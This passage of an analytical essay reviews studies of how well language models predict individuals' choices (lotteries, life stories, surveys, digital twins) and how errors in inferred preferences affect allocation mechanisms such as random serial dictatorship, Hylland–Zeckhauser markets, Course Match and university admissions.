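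To compare verdicts, the researchers simulated panels of five people, with a rating of 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Removing inconsistent people from the pool changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Panels made up only of inconsistent people gave a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 11 prompts. The headline figure probably comes from adding these counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Even the 11.3% is likely to be higher than for ordinary prompts, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline cases, where a small change in a panel can change the majority. It would help to know how many verdicts would change if half the raters were removed at random.

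There is a more serious problem with how the researchers decided who was inconsistent. They did not use repeated questions for this. They grouped the prompts by topic and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a topic / variance expected if the prompts were grouped at random

A low inconsistency figure means that someone gives similar ratings to prompts on the same topic. But Li and colleagues' prompts range from harmless to clearly dangerous, so similar ratings are not always desirable. Someone who gives 5 to an innocent question about children and 95 to a dangerous one may be scored as inconsistent, while someone who gives 80 to anything that mentions children is scored as consistent. This might also help explain why the raters scored as more consistent were stricter (the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65). People who are alarmed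 by a whole topic will tend to give all of its prompts high ratings.

The removal experiment therefore shows that two groups of people judge harm differently, and that the overall verdict depends on which group a company listens to. It does not show that the stricter group's preferences are more genuine or better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent people would improve the models that companies train on the data. Li and colleagues treat disagreement as useful information, and found that AI models predicted people's ratings better when tailored to the individual.

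People who answer at random still have interests. Someone who answers randomly about reactor safety would still be harmed by a meltdown, and a tenant who cannot say consistently what a degree of warmth is worth still gets cold. A system that ignores her answers and relies on other people's in effect treats her as wanting what they want. It should at least detect that her choices conflict, even if it leaves open which of them should count towards her welfare. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the questions would add only $250 to a $5,000 rating project. With those repeats, a developer could keep an inconsistent person in the data and treat her preferences as uncertain, instead of replacing them with someone else's.

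## How well AI systems predict one person's choices

A system can predict a person's next choice without estimating her tradeoff rates. An agent that starts charging a woman's car as soon as she plugs it in may do what she would have done on most evenings, yet have no estimate of how much she would have to save before she agreed to wait. It could also estimate that rate correctly without identifying what she would endorse, meaning what she would stand by after seeing the consequences and thinking it over. Most tests of AI systems measure only how well the systems predict the next choice, because that is the easiest to check.

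### Learning from choices or from instructions

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang compared two ways of telling an AI agent what one wants. In their experiment, 267 American adults each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each person then spent at least a minute writing an instruction for an agent that would make similar choices for her, with her past choices on the screen. Finally, she made 13 new choices herself. One agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, received her first 13 choices, and another received only her instruction. Her bonus came from one lottery that either she or an agent had chosen, so she had a reason to choose carefully and write a useful instruction.

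The agent given the choices matched 74% of the new ones, and the agent given the instruction matched 71%. The difference is statistically clear but is less than half a question out of 13.

Neither figure means much without a baseline. Random guessing would match 50% of choices, and Claude matched 65% with no information about the person. Seeing the person's 13 choices therefore added nine percentage points, or a little over one more correct prediction. A standard economic model, which estimates how much each person dislikes risk and allows for random error, matched 75%, which was not statistically different from Claude's result with the choices. With the choices, Claude was right 99% of the time on easy questions, where one lottery was usually much better, but only 69% of the time on hard ones. The second set of questions contained no exact repeats, so we can't tell how often people would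 have answered the same question differently.

Claude predicted a person's choices about as well from two of her past answers to hard questions as from everything she had written in her instruction. With two answers to easy questions, it was only 68% accurate, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

Ellis and Huang think people's instructions did worse because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. To test this, they had Claude write an instruction from each person's 13 choices, following the same directions that people had received. An agent given the AI-written instructions matched 73%, which was not statistically different from the result for an agent given the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. People were more likely to use words such as "highest" and "chance", while Claude more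 often used "expected" and "value". This matters for schemes such as Rusak, Manning and Horton's, in which a language model extracts preferences from free text.

The AI-written instructions show that the relevant information can be put into words. But Claude wrote them by summarising choices that people had already made, so those people may not have had a rule in mind that they failed to express. Someone with no settled attitude to risk, who worked out each answer as she went along, would also struggle to write down a rule, but her choices could still form a pattern that Claude could describe.

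The comparison also favoured choices because the agents had to predict more choices of the same kind. Preference reversals suggest that 13 choices might have been a poor guide to the prices the same people would name.

### Choices that break the standard rule

Instructions did worst for people whose choices conflicted with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In this theory, a person multiplies the utility of each prize by its probability, adds up the results and picks the lottery with the higher total. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices that many people find natural but that no set of utilities can explain.

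The experiment included two sets of questions designed to reveal such choices. One set used the following probabilities, to which I have added prizes for illustration:

- A: $30 for certain.
- B: an 80% chance of $40.
- C: a 25% chance of $30.
- D: a 20% chance of $40.

The choice between C and D is the choice between A and B with every chance of winning divided by four. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, someone who prefers A to B must have

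*u*($30) > 0.8 × *u*($40)

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × *u*($30) > 0.2 × *u*($40)

so she should also prefer C to D. Choosing A and then D is called the *common ratio effect*.

Another question offered A, a certain $30, against a lottery with a 20% chance of $40, a 75% chance of $30 and a 5% chance of nothing. Both options include a 75% chance of $30, which should not affect the decision. Replacing that shared $30 with nothing gives the earlier choice between C, a 25% chance of $30, and D, a 20% chance of $40. Someone who takes the certain $30 here but chooses D over C shows the *common consequence effect*.

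Ellis and Huang also counted switches in the opposite direction, so each person could show up to four of these effects. A quarter of people showed none, and for them the choices and the instructions were about equally useful. For each additional effect, accuracy was 4.1 points lower for the agent with the instruction and 2.6 points lower for the agent with the choices. For someone who showed all four, the estimates imply accuracies of about 61% with the instruction and 68% with the choices.

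One explanation is that these people have more complicated preferences. They would need to describe how they feel about certainty and small probabilities as well as money, whereas their choices reflect all of this without any explanation. Random answers probably account for some of the pattern too. Someone who tossed a coin for every question would show two of the four effects on average, and nobody could predict her next answer. But it isn't obvious why randomness would make predictions based on instructions worse than predictions based on choices.

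People were poor judges of which method suited them. The agent given the choices predicted better for 46% of people and the agent given the instruction for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Before making new choices, each person had picked one of the two agents to act for her. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that predicted better, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong.

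The main results were similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But when an agent had both a person's choices and her instruction, and these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instruction in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Two people with the same history and instruction could therefore get different lotteries because their agents ran on different companies' models.

### Choosing between whole lives

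In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied tradeoffs that matter more than choices between lotteries, such as how much income a longer life is worth. They asked Americans to read two completed life stories and say which life they would prefer for themselves. One story follows a folk musician who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers started with 28 basic stories and randomly varied income, age at death and other details, such as whether the person had a hard time at work. Their main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people.

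GPT-5.4 was given the same choices and told nothing about the people except that they were American adults. The survey results were not yet public, so it could not have copied them. It agreed with a given person about 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. Another person who had read the same two stories agreed with that person only 61% of the time.

A steady report of the typical opinion will usually predict a person's choice better than one stranger's answer, because the stranger may have unusual tastes or answer carelessly. GPT-5.4 could therefore have outperformed fellow citizens without knowing these people any better. To separate taste from carelessness, Abdel Haq and colleagues showed 2,051 people the same pair of stories again about four weeks later, and the participants chose the same life 74% of the time.

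The researchers assume that each person has a settled preference, which she follows except when she answers at random, with probability ν. Her two answers then agree more often than chance only if she follows her preference both times, which gives

share of matching answers − share of differing answers = (1 − ν)²

The left-hand side was 0.49, so ν is about 0.30, which means people behaved as if they answered at random 30% of the time.

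Different people disagreed more often than this carelessness could explain, so their tastes must differ. The model implies that, for a typical pair, 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% the other. It also implies that GPT-5.4 correctly inferred the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned first. These accuracy estimates have standard errors of about 12 points, so they are compatible with both perfect inference and much lower accuracy.

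Under the same model, a system that always predicted the majority's preferred life would match about 71% of individual answers. GPT-5.4 was close to this limit for systems that treat everyone alike. A system that knew each person's settled preference would match about 85%, since it would be wrong only when someone answered at random and happened to pick the other story. If a system that treats everyone alike allocated lives, it would give one person in five a life that goes against their settled preference.

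Telling GPT-5.4 about each person did little to improve its predictions. The researchers gave it the person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, along with their answers to eight questions on topics such as risk, hardship and the importance of a long life. GPT-5.4 changed many of its choices, but still agreed with the person between 66% and 68% of the time. The researchers say that revealing the preferences of specific individuals "lies beyond what we can establish".

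The calculation also assumes that people have settled preferences. If a woman gave more weight to family in March and to income in April, with good reasons both times, the model would count her change of mind as carelessness. Some of the 30% may therefore come from people constructing their preferences differently the second time.

### Putting a price on a longer life

The experiment can also test whether GPT-5.4 recovers the rates at which people trade one feature of a story for another. To calculate these rates, the researchers measured how strongly each feature affected people's choices, then divided one effect by another, such as the effect of longevity by the effect of income. Random answers do not change this ratio.

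When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it responded 1.84 times as strongly as people did to longevity and 1.27 times as strongly to income. Its choices therefore implied a monetary value for a longer life about 45% higher than people's choices did (1.84/1.27 ≈ 1.45). The implied value of avoiding hardship at work was 32% lower. The human estimates are imprecise, and neither difference in monetary value is statistically significant.

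When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, it predicted choices slightly better but recovered the rates less accurately, overvaluing longevity by 126% and the avoidance of hardship by 75%. The older GPT-4o predicted choices less well than GPT-5.4, but its rates were closer to people's: 5% too low for longevity and 20% too high for avoiding hardship. Luck may explain some of these differences, but, as with the models of voting districts, the best predictor was not the best at recovering preferences. These rates are also averages, and a pension adviser needs to know what one particular client would give up.

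The order of the stories also affected the choices. People slightly favoured the story in one position, and GPT-5.4, answering directly, favoured the other position about five times as strongly. Researchers can cancel out this bias by randomising the order over thousands of pairs, but an agent making a single choice for one person would have to consider the options in both orders, and might get two different answers.

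### Simulating someone from an interview

Eight attitude questions may give a system too little information. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected much more for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 American adults about their lives, families, work and politics. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. A language model read each person's interview and tried to answer as that person had.

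The original version used GPT-4o and became known for an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by people's *retest consistency* (how often they gave the same answer two weeks later), not the share of answers the simulations got right. If a simulation matches 60% of a woman's answers and she repeats 80% of them two weeks later, its relative score is 60/80, or 75%.

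This allows for the fact that people are not perfectly consistent, but it makes weak predictions look strong. Park and colleagues have since rebuilt the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. With a person's interview and her other survey answers, the new version matched 72.8% of her answers to the survey. People matched 79.5% of their own, so the relative score is 92%. But giving everyone the most common answer to each question would match 59.3%, which is a relative score of 75% for a method that can't tell any two people apart. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between the most common answer and people's own consistency the simulations covered:

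(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 67%

That is a substantial achievement, though it sounds less like a nearly finished job than 92% does.

A system's accuracy can also exceed a person's retest consistency. In the model of the life-story experiment, people agreed with themselves 74% of the time, but a system that always predicted their settled preferences would match 85% of their answers. A retest compares two answers that may both be careless, whereas a prediction is compared with only one. A relative score of 100% could therefore still leave a good deal to learn about the person.

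The relative score also doesn't reveal mistakes that people repeat. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, one student kept choosing one bet but pricing the other higher. A simulation of him could score very well by reproducing both habits, and we still wouldn't know which bet he really preferred.

The accuracy score also doesn't show whether the simulations tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose people rate their need for a service from 1 to 7, and every simulation is wrong by one point. If half are too high and half too low, the errors cancel out when a planner adds up demand, but if all are too high, the planner will provide too much, even though the accuracy score is the same.

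### New questions and real money

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found many shared mistakes of this kind. They tested "digital twins", simulations based on a person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. In earlier results, the twins had reached an accuracy of 71.7%, or about 88% of people's own consistency, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies and compared the people's answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes.

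The accuracy score measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The twins, which used GPT-4.1 and hundreds of each person's answers, averaged 74.8%. Simulations that had only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 74.6%, GPT-4.1 with no personal information scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%. The personal answers therefore improved accuracy by 1.4 percentage points over no personal information and by 0.2 points over demographic facts alone.

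The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart. The average correlation between the twins' answers and people's was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the simulations based on demographics. Peng and colleagues explain that this can happen even if the twins are no more accurate. Suppose one person rates her lack of control over her life at 2 and another rates hers at 4. Simulations based on demographics might give both a 3, while twins might give them 3 and 5. All of these answers are one point off, but the twins' answers are in the right order. The right order may be enough to decide which of two people should get the last place on a course, but not how many places to fund.

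The twins' average answer differed significantly from the people's on 105 of the 164 outcomes, and the twins' answers varied less on 154. Their answers also showed more comfort with hiring by algorithm and were more rational than those of the people they represented. They did not reproduce the attraction effect, in which a useless extra option changes what people choose. They showed no tendency to stick with a default option in a newly designed test, but a strong one in a classic test, which was probably in GPT-4.1's training data. A designer who tested a menu on such twins might wrongly conclude that its layout would not affect anyone's choices.

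Park and colleagues got better results because many of their survey questions were close to what they already knew about the person. They estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four more in ten. The best version of their simulations also had the person's answers to other questions from the same survey. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a similar pattern in work by Kim and Lee, whose language model filled in missing survey answers well but did less well on questions that nobody had been asked. An allocator has to make this harder kind of prediction whenever goods or jobs are new to people.

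The simulations in Park and colleagues also did poorly when people had to divide real money. In one game, for example, participants decided how much of a sum to give to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations based on interviews and surveys were wrong by 0.29 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Within each game, the correlation between simulated and real choices was only 0.11, compared with 0.44 between people's first and second choices. The simulations tended to choose whatever would earn the most money. An interview can evidently reveal a good deal about someone's politics and religion but not how much she would give up for another person.

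Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, examined why interviews might fall short. After an AI-led interview, 46 adults answered 25 questions about dilemmas in which two values or obligations conflicted. GPT-5 matched 40.0% of their answers with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the participants. The most common answer among the other participants matched 40.7%. Although the sample was small, the results suggest that the transcript is unlikely to improve accuracy by more than about three points.

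The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 examine the errors on multiple-choice questions. In 85% of cases, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's answer over the alternatives. But the same transcripts improved GPT-5's guesses about people's personality types, from 33% correct to 54%. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal traits but not "decision policies". Someone may talk sincerely for an hour about valuing honesty and loyalty without saying which she would put first when deciding whether to report a friend.

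### Whether stronger models have helped

The table shows how well each system performed with and without information about the individual. The studies used different questions, and Peng and colleagues measured closeness instead of exact matches, so the meaningful comparison is within each row.

| Study | Model | Without personal information | With personal information | People's own retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
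| *Should I State or Should I Show?* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% | 71% from an instruction, 74% from 13 choices | None reported |
| Abdel Haq and colleagues | GPT-5.4, answering directly | 66% | 68% from demographics and attitudes | 74% |
| Park and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% from the most common answer | 73% from an interview and a survey | 80% |
| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 73% | 75% from over 500 answers | None reported |
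| Su and colleagues | GPT-5 | 39% | 40% from an interview | None reported |

Moving from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 improved the survey predictions of Park and colleagues by about four points. Simulations with interviews and surveys gained just 0.2 points more than those with only demographic information, a difference that could easily be chance. The stronger model was mostly better at predicting what a given type of person would say. It did not improve predictions overall in the money games. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models' predictions of personality stayed close to the population average, so a low average error did not show that they had captured the individual.

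Training on other people's answers to the same questions helped more. When Park and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on such answers, its accuracy on the survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. A conventional statistical method reached 72.6%, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5. None of the five studies in the table used the newest models, which may predict better. But even a more capable model can't learn how someone would resolve a dilemma from a transcript that doesn't contain that information.

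### Choices people would take back

All of these tests count a prediction as correct if it matches what the person chose or said, whether or not she would stand by it. When Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviewers pressed students about their contradictory answers about bets, most of the students changed an answer. A system that had predicted the original answers perfectly would therefore have predicted some that the students were ready to take back.

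Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether language models recover what people want from life or reproduce biases that people share. They suggest testing models on decisions where researchers already know the best answer and people often get it wrong, to see whether a model gives the best answer or repeats the common mistake. This would work for a lottery in which one option is better in every way, but not for a choice between a longer life and a richer one, where the only authority is the person herself. For that choice, researchers would have to show her the agent's choice and its consequences, give her time to reconsider, and find out which option she kept.

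## How unstable preferences affect assignments

When a system misjudges what one person wants, someone else may also get the wrong thing, because whatever goes to the first person is no longer available to the second. The damage depends on whether people's errors tend in the same direction and on the rule the system uses to turn answers into assignments.

### One reversal, two wrong assignments

Suppose a manager has two prizes to give out, A and B, and asks two people what each is worth to them. The first says $4 for A and $9 for B. The second says $4 for A and $6 for B. The manager can assign the prizes in two ways:

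- B to the first person and A to the second, for a stated value of 9 + 4 = 13.
- A to the first person and B to the second, for a stated value of 4 + 6 = 10.

A manager who maximises stated value will give B to the first person and A to the second. But suppose the first person's preference reverses when she sees the prizes side by side, as many people's did in the experiments with bets, and she would then choose A. The second person would choose B, so both would want to swap. The second person's answers were consistent, but she has the prize she likes less because of the first person's answers.

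Charging for the prizes would make things worse. In one standard kind of auction, each winner pays the value the others lose because she took part. Without the first person, the second would have had a $6 prize instead of a $4 one, so the first person pays $2 for a prize she would have turned down if given the choice.

The manager compares how much more each person says B is worth than A. The difference is $5 for the first person and $2 for the second, so the first person could overprice B by up to $3 without changing the assignment. If both people overpriced B by the same amount, the assignment would also stay the same.

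Letting people swap assignments afterwards would fix the problem, as long as they trust their choices between options more than the prices they put on them. Nurses can often swap shifts, but families usually can't swap school places, and patients can't swap transplanted kidneys.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A planner who needs only a total is in a better position. Suppose 10,000 people say what a new bus service is worth to them, and their answers are wrong by amounts with a standard deviation of $4. If the errors are independent, so that one person's error tells us nothing about another's, most of them cancel. The error in the average answer has a standard deviation of only

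$4 / √10,000 = $0.04

The planner can know the service's average value per person to within a few cents and still know very little about any particular passenger.

Errors that everyone shares do not cancel when answers are averaged. If the wording of a survey adds $1 to every answer, the average will be $1 too high however many people take part. Suppose a service costs $10 per person and is worth $9.50. The average answer will be about $10.50, and the planner will pay for something that costs more than it is worth. Elicitation procedures can cause errors like this, since nearly everyone who chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other reverses in the same direction.

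When a system decides who gets something, the harm comes from errors that are independent between people. Suppose two people want the last seat on a trip, which is worth $12 to one and $10 to the other. Adding $1 to both answers leaves them in the same order. But if each answer has an independent error with a standard deviation of $4, the error in the gap between them has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or $5.66, and the seat will go to the wrong person about 36% of the time. If the seat were worth $20 to one and $10 to the other, that would happen only about 4% of the time. Mistakes are therefore most likely when the two values are close and the total value lost is small, although the person wrongly passed over still loses the full value of the seat.

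The errors do more damage when many people compete, because a system that picks the highest answers also tends to pick the largest overestimates. For example, 10,000 people might apply for 1,000 free places on a course. If their true valuations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $3, and their errors have a standard deviation of $4, their stated valuations have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = $5. The 1,000 people with the highest stated valuations will, on average, value the course at $8.77 more than the typical applicant does when asked, but it is truly worth only $3.16 more to them. A system that knew the true valuations could have found 1,000 people to whom the course was worth an average of $5.26 more, so the errors lose 40% of the possible gain. The people who get places overstate their valuations by about $5.60 on average, even though the errors average almost nothing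 across all applicants.

According to Strange Loop Canon, a theoretical paper by Annie Liang finds that if personalities differ in enough ways, someone looking for a partner does better by meeting two people in person than by having an AI search through infinitely many imperfect AI representations of people. Strange Loop Canon also simulated a marketplace and found that moderate noise in customers' preferences made little difference to the benefits of central matching. But the simulation used random noise and measured benefits for the market as a whole, and such errors do the least harm under those conditions.

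### A random queue and a market with pretend money

Some allocation mechanisms require less information about people's preferences than others. *Random serial dictatorship* requires very little. People are put in a random order, and each in turn takes their favorite of the remaining options. Nobody can do better by pretending to want something else. If people choose in person when their turn comes, they don't need to rank the options in advance, and premise 4 no longer applies, because their preferences are elicited and acted on in a single step.

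But this rule ignores how strongly people feel. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a market that takes this into account. The *Hylland–Zeckhauser market* gives everyone the same budget of pretend money to spend on chances of getting each item. The system sets prices so that the chances people buy add up to one for every item, then assigns the items by a lottery with those chances.

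Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara must each do one of three tasks, A, B and C, and all three people like A best and C least. On a scale where A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, B is worth 0.2 to Ann and Ben but 0.8 to Cara. Under random serial dictatorship, each person has a one-in-three chance of getting each task. Ann and Ben therefore each have an expected utility of (1 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.4, and Cara has (1 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.6.

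In the market, Ann, Ben and Cara each have 100 tokens. Getting A for certain costs 200 tokens, getting B for certain costs 100, and C is free. Cara buys B for certain, which gives her a utility of 0.8. Ann and Ben each buy a 50% chance of A and get C otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.5. All three do better than they did in the queue.

The gain depends on knowing that Cara likes B nearly as much as A. Suppose a system infers this, but B is really worth only 0.3 to her. The system still buys B for her, so she gets 0.3, whereas the queue would have given her an expected (1 + 0.3 + 0)/3 = 0.43. She is worse off even though the system ranked her tasks correctly. Buying B helps her only if it is worth more than 0.5 to her, halfway between her worst task and her best, and people who are sure of their ranking may be quite unsure whether a task is above that midpoint.

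### Ranking 50 tasks

To use the Hylland–Zeckhauser market for jobs, people would have to put a number on every job, which few would have the patience to do. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, had a language model supply the numbers. They recruited 781 people from Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. Each participant wrote a short note telling a friend which tasks to pick for her and which to avoid. She then ranked 50 tasks by rearranging a list that began in random order. Last, she applied for one task, knowing that she might get nothing if other people applied for it too.

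Most people did not finish sorting. To measure how far they got, the researchers counted the fewest tasks that would have to be moved to turn the starting order into the final one. For example, turning 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 takes one move, putting task 1 at the front. Fully sorting 50 tasks from a random order takes about 39 moves on average, but the participants' final lists were only about 19 moves from where they had started. That is roughly what we would expect from people who placed 20 tasks and left the other 30 as they found them. They typically began with their favourite and worked down. Many of their moves put a task in the top ten and some put one at the very bottom, but few put one between ranks 20 and 45.

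The language model then gave every task a utility between 0 and 1. The person's own top-ranked task got 1, and the task the model judged to be her worst from reading her note got 0. For each of the others, the model estimated the probability *p* at which she would be equally happy to do that task for certain or to take a gamble with a probability *p* of getting her best task and 1 − *p* of getting her worst, and it used *p* as the task's utility.

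The model's rankings matched people's own much better than chance, and the match was closer for people who had moved more tasks. Rusak and colleagues think this shows that unfinished rankings make the model look less accurate than it is. That must be partly right, since no model can predict a random order from a person's note. But people who moved more tasks may also have written better notes or had firmer preferences.

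Two days later, 704 of the participants came back for a simpler test. The researchers had placed each of them in simulated markets of 50 people, and now showed them the tasks they would have received under three rules. Random serial dictatorship used people's own rankings, and the Hylland–Zeckhauser market used the model's utilities. Under the third rule, people got the task they had applied for unless they lost a draw against others who wanted it. Participants picked the task they liked best without knowing which rule had produced it.

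Some participants saw results from an uncongested market, in which the others' rankings were very different from their own. About 45% of them chose the task they had applied for, about 35% chose the task from the serial dictatorship, and roughly a fifth chose the task from the AI-based market. The rest saw results from a congested market, in which everyone wanted similar things. A considerably larger share of this group chose the AI-based market's task, but the serial dictatorship's tasks were the most popular. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result when it states that people prefer the AI-generated matches to simpler alternatives under high congestion.

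It is also hard to tell whether people were responding to the allocation rule or to how preferences were obtained, because the AI-based market differed from the serial dictatorship in both. A good rule may have made up for poor inferences, or the reverse. Running the serial dictatorship on the model's rankings would have helped to separate the two effects.

In the simulations, the Hylland–Zeckhauser market produced much higher welfare than the other rules when tastes overlapped. But Rusak and colleagues calculated welfare from the same utilities that the market had used to assign the tasks. If the model had wrongly estimated that Cara loved task B, giving it to her would still have counted as a success. The researchers recognise this risk of circularity and used the follow-up to check for it.

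The follow-up did not test the model where it could help most, in the unsorted middle of the list. Even in congested markets, 67% of people saw at least one task from their own top ten. Strange Loop Canon describes a newer experiment by the same team in which people ranked between 10 and 100 options. As the list grew, their effort levelled off and their choices became less stable, while assessing one more option took the model almost no extra work. The experiment is probably part of *Taste-as-Program*, a project that *Benjamin Manning Resume* lists as in progress.

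### Why people leave the middle unsorted

The participants may have known how they would rank the middle of the list and reasonably seen no point in doing it. When the researchers simulated serial dictatorships with random groups of 50 participants, about 90% of people got one of their top 15 tasks, so the order of tasks 30 and 31 would almost never matter. Even with higher stakes, when teams of business students ranked 31 companies knowing that they would spend a whole term working for one of them, many left their lists partly unsorted. They too may have expected to get a company near the top of their lists.

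Many participants may have been indifferent. Of the 50 tasks, 39 paid either $3.50 for 15 minutes or $4 for 20 minutes. The list included a "Moral Dilemma Task" and an "Ethical Dilemma Task" with the same pay and length and almost the same description, so a strong preference between them would be surprising.

Others may not have had a preference yet. Someone who has never described her dreams to a researcher or given feedback on a virtual reality simulation may not know which she would rather do until she has to pick one.

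The effect of letting the model fill in the gaps depends on which explanation is right. It saves people work if they were avoiding effort and does no harm if they were indifferent, but if they had no preference, it invents one and reports it to two decimal places. The instructions to the model suggested 0.83, 0.81 and 0.78 for three tasks that a person likes about equally, and the Hylland–Zeckhauser market would treat those differences as real.

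The notes also varied in how useful they were. One participant refused any task that needed a microphone or webcam, a clear rule that a model can apply to any future task. Another was happy to spend five to ten minutes for at least 50 cents, or $3 to $6 an hour. Every task in the study paid more than $10 an hour, so the model could not tell from her note how much extra pay would make up for an extra ten minutes, and had to supply that rate itself.

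A small bonus on one of two options can separate indifference from having no opinion, and it would help here too. Researchers could offer people pairs of tasks from the middle of their lists with a bonus on one task, then repeat the offer a week later with the bonus on the other. Someone who had only been saving effort when ranking the tasks would mostly choose the same one both times.

### Choosing courses with a proxy

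The Wharton School and Columbia Business School have adopted Course Match, a system that allocates courses through a market with pretend money. Students put a value on each course and adjust it for pairs of courses that go well or badly together. The system gives students almost equal budgets, then searches for prices at which the timetables they can afford come close to filling the seats.

Before Wharton adopted Course Match, the economists Eric Budish and Judd Kessler compared it with the school's previous auction in a laboratory experiment. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, report that students were happier with their Course Match timetables and thought the system fairer. Yet the students made little use of the adjustments for pairs of courses, and some of the values they entered appeared to be mistakes. A new allocation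 mechanism can improve on the old one even when people report their preferences imperfectly, as long as it does better with the reports they actually give.

Soumalias and colleagues then tried to correct the mistakes with an AI proxy. A student writes one paragraph about what she wants, such as morning laboratory sessions and a free day each week. The proxy reads it and answers a series of questions about which of two timetables she would prefer. A second program combines those answers with the values she entered and chooses her courses.

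In their tests, this raised the value of a student's timetable by 19.3% compared with relying on the values she had entered, and she preferred the new timetable in 74% of cases. An earlier method, in which students answered 20 such questions themselves, raised it by 14.2%. The 19.3% gain is large for one paragraph of writing, but the students were simulated. Each began with a complete set of numerical utilities, which a language model described in a paragraph. The tests therefore show that a proxy can recover preferences from a description of them, but not what happens when a student has no firm view on whether she would rather take statistics on Monday or marketing on Thursday.

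The courses also had unlimited places, so every simulated student could have whichever five courses the program rated best for her, and one student's mistake could never take a seat from another. The 19.3% therefore measures how well the system learned what individuals wanted, not how well it allocated scarce places.

The proxies chose the right timetable more than 71% of the time with every language model tested. Soumalias and colleagues prove that, with their training method, a student's true valuation gives the best fit to her proxy's answers as long as the proxy is right more than half the time. This is reassuring if the proxy's errors are random, but a proxy could be right 71% of the time and still be wrong whenever a choice involved early classes. The program would then wrongly learn that the student likes early classes.

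Huang, Marmolejo-Cossío and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, ran similar tests in auctions where people bid on bundles of goods. Their best proxy achieved good results with a fifth of the questions that a conventional method needed. It multiplied the values it had inferred by 0.75 before bidding, because overestimating a bidder's values can push up prices and leave her paying more than her bundle is worth. This protects against a proxy that overestimates every value, but not against one that ranks the wrong bundle first, since cutting every value by a quarter leaves their order unchanged. Language models played the bidders here too, and a model revised each bidder's preferences before the auction to make them clear and consistent, so the tests left out the unclear and inconsistent preferences that real bidders would bring.

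### The university that replies first

German university admissions provide evidence from real, high-stakes assignments. For some courses, students apply to several programmes through a central website, and universities send offers over several weeks. A student can accept an offer straight away or hold it while she waits for others. Early offers don't expire during this period, so she loses nothing by waiting.

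The economists Julien Grenet, YingHua He and Dorothea Kübler found that students were more likely to accept an early offer, even though early offers did not come from more desirable programmes. If students had started with complete rankings, the order of the offers should not have mattered. For example, a student who prefers Munich to Cologne would turn down Cologne whichever offer came first.

Grenet and his colleagues explain this by the time it takes students to find out what they want. It makes sense for them to spend that time learning about universities that have already offered them a place. A student with an early offer from Cologne reads about its courses and perhaps visits the city. By the time Munich replies, she knows she would like Cologne and has only a vague idea of Munich. On this account she is discovering her preferences in a sensible way, but the order of the offers has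 still affected where she will study.

A system that treats acceptances as revealed preferences will partly measure how early each offer arrived. If it recorded that students chose Cologne over Munich and recommended Cologne to next year's applicants, the recommendation would partly reflect Cologne's quicker admissions office. The effect would not average out across students, because the same office would write to thousands of them early.

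The researchers suggest sending the early offers together on a fixed date, so that students know which universities are open to them before they start investigating. The speed at which admissions offices process paperwork would then no longer determine which universities students learn about. The offices would not need any more information about the students than they have now.

### Who should get the kidney

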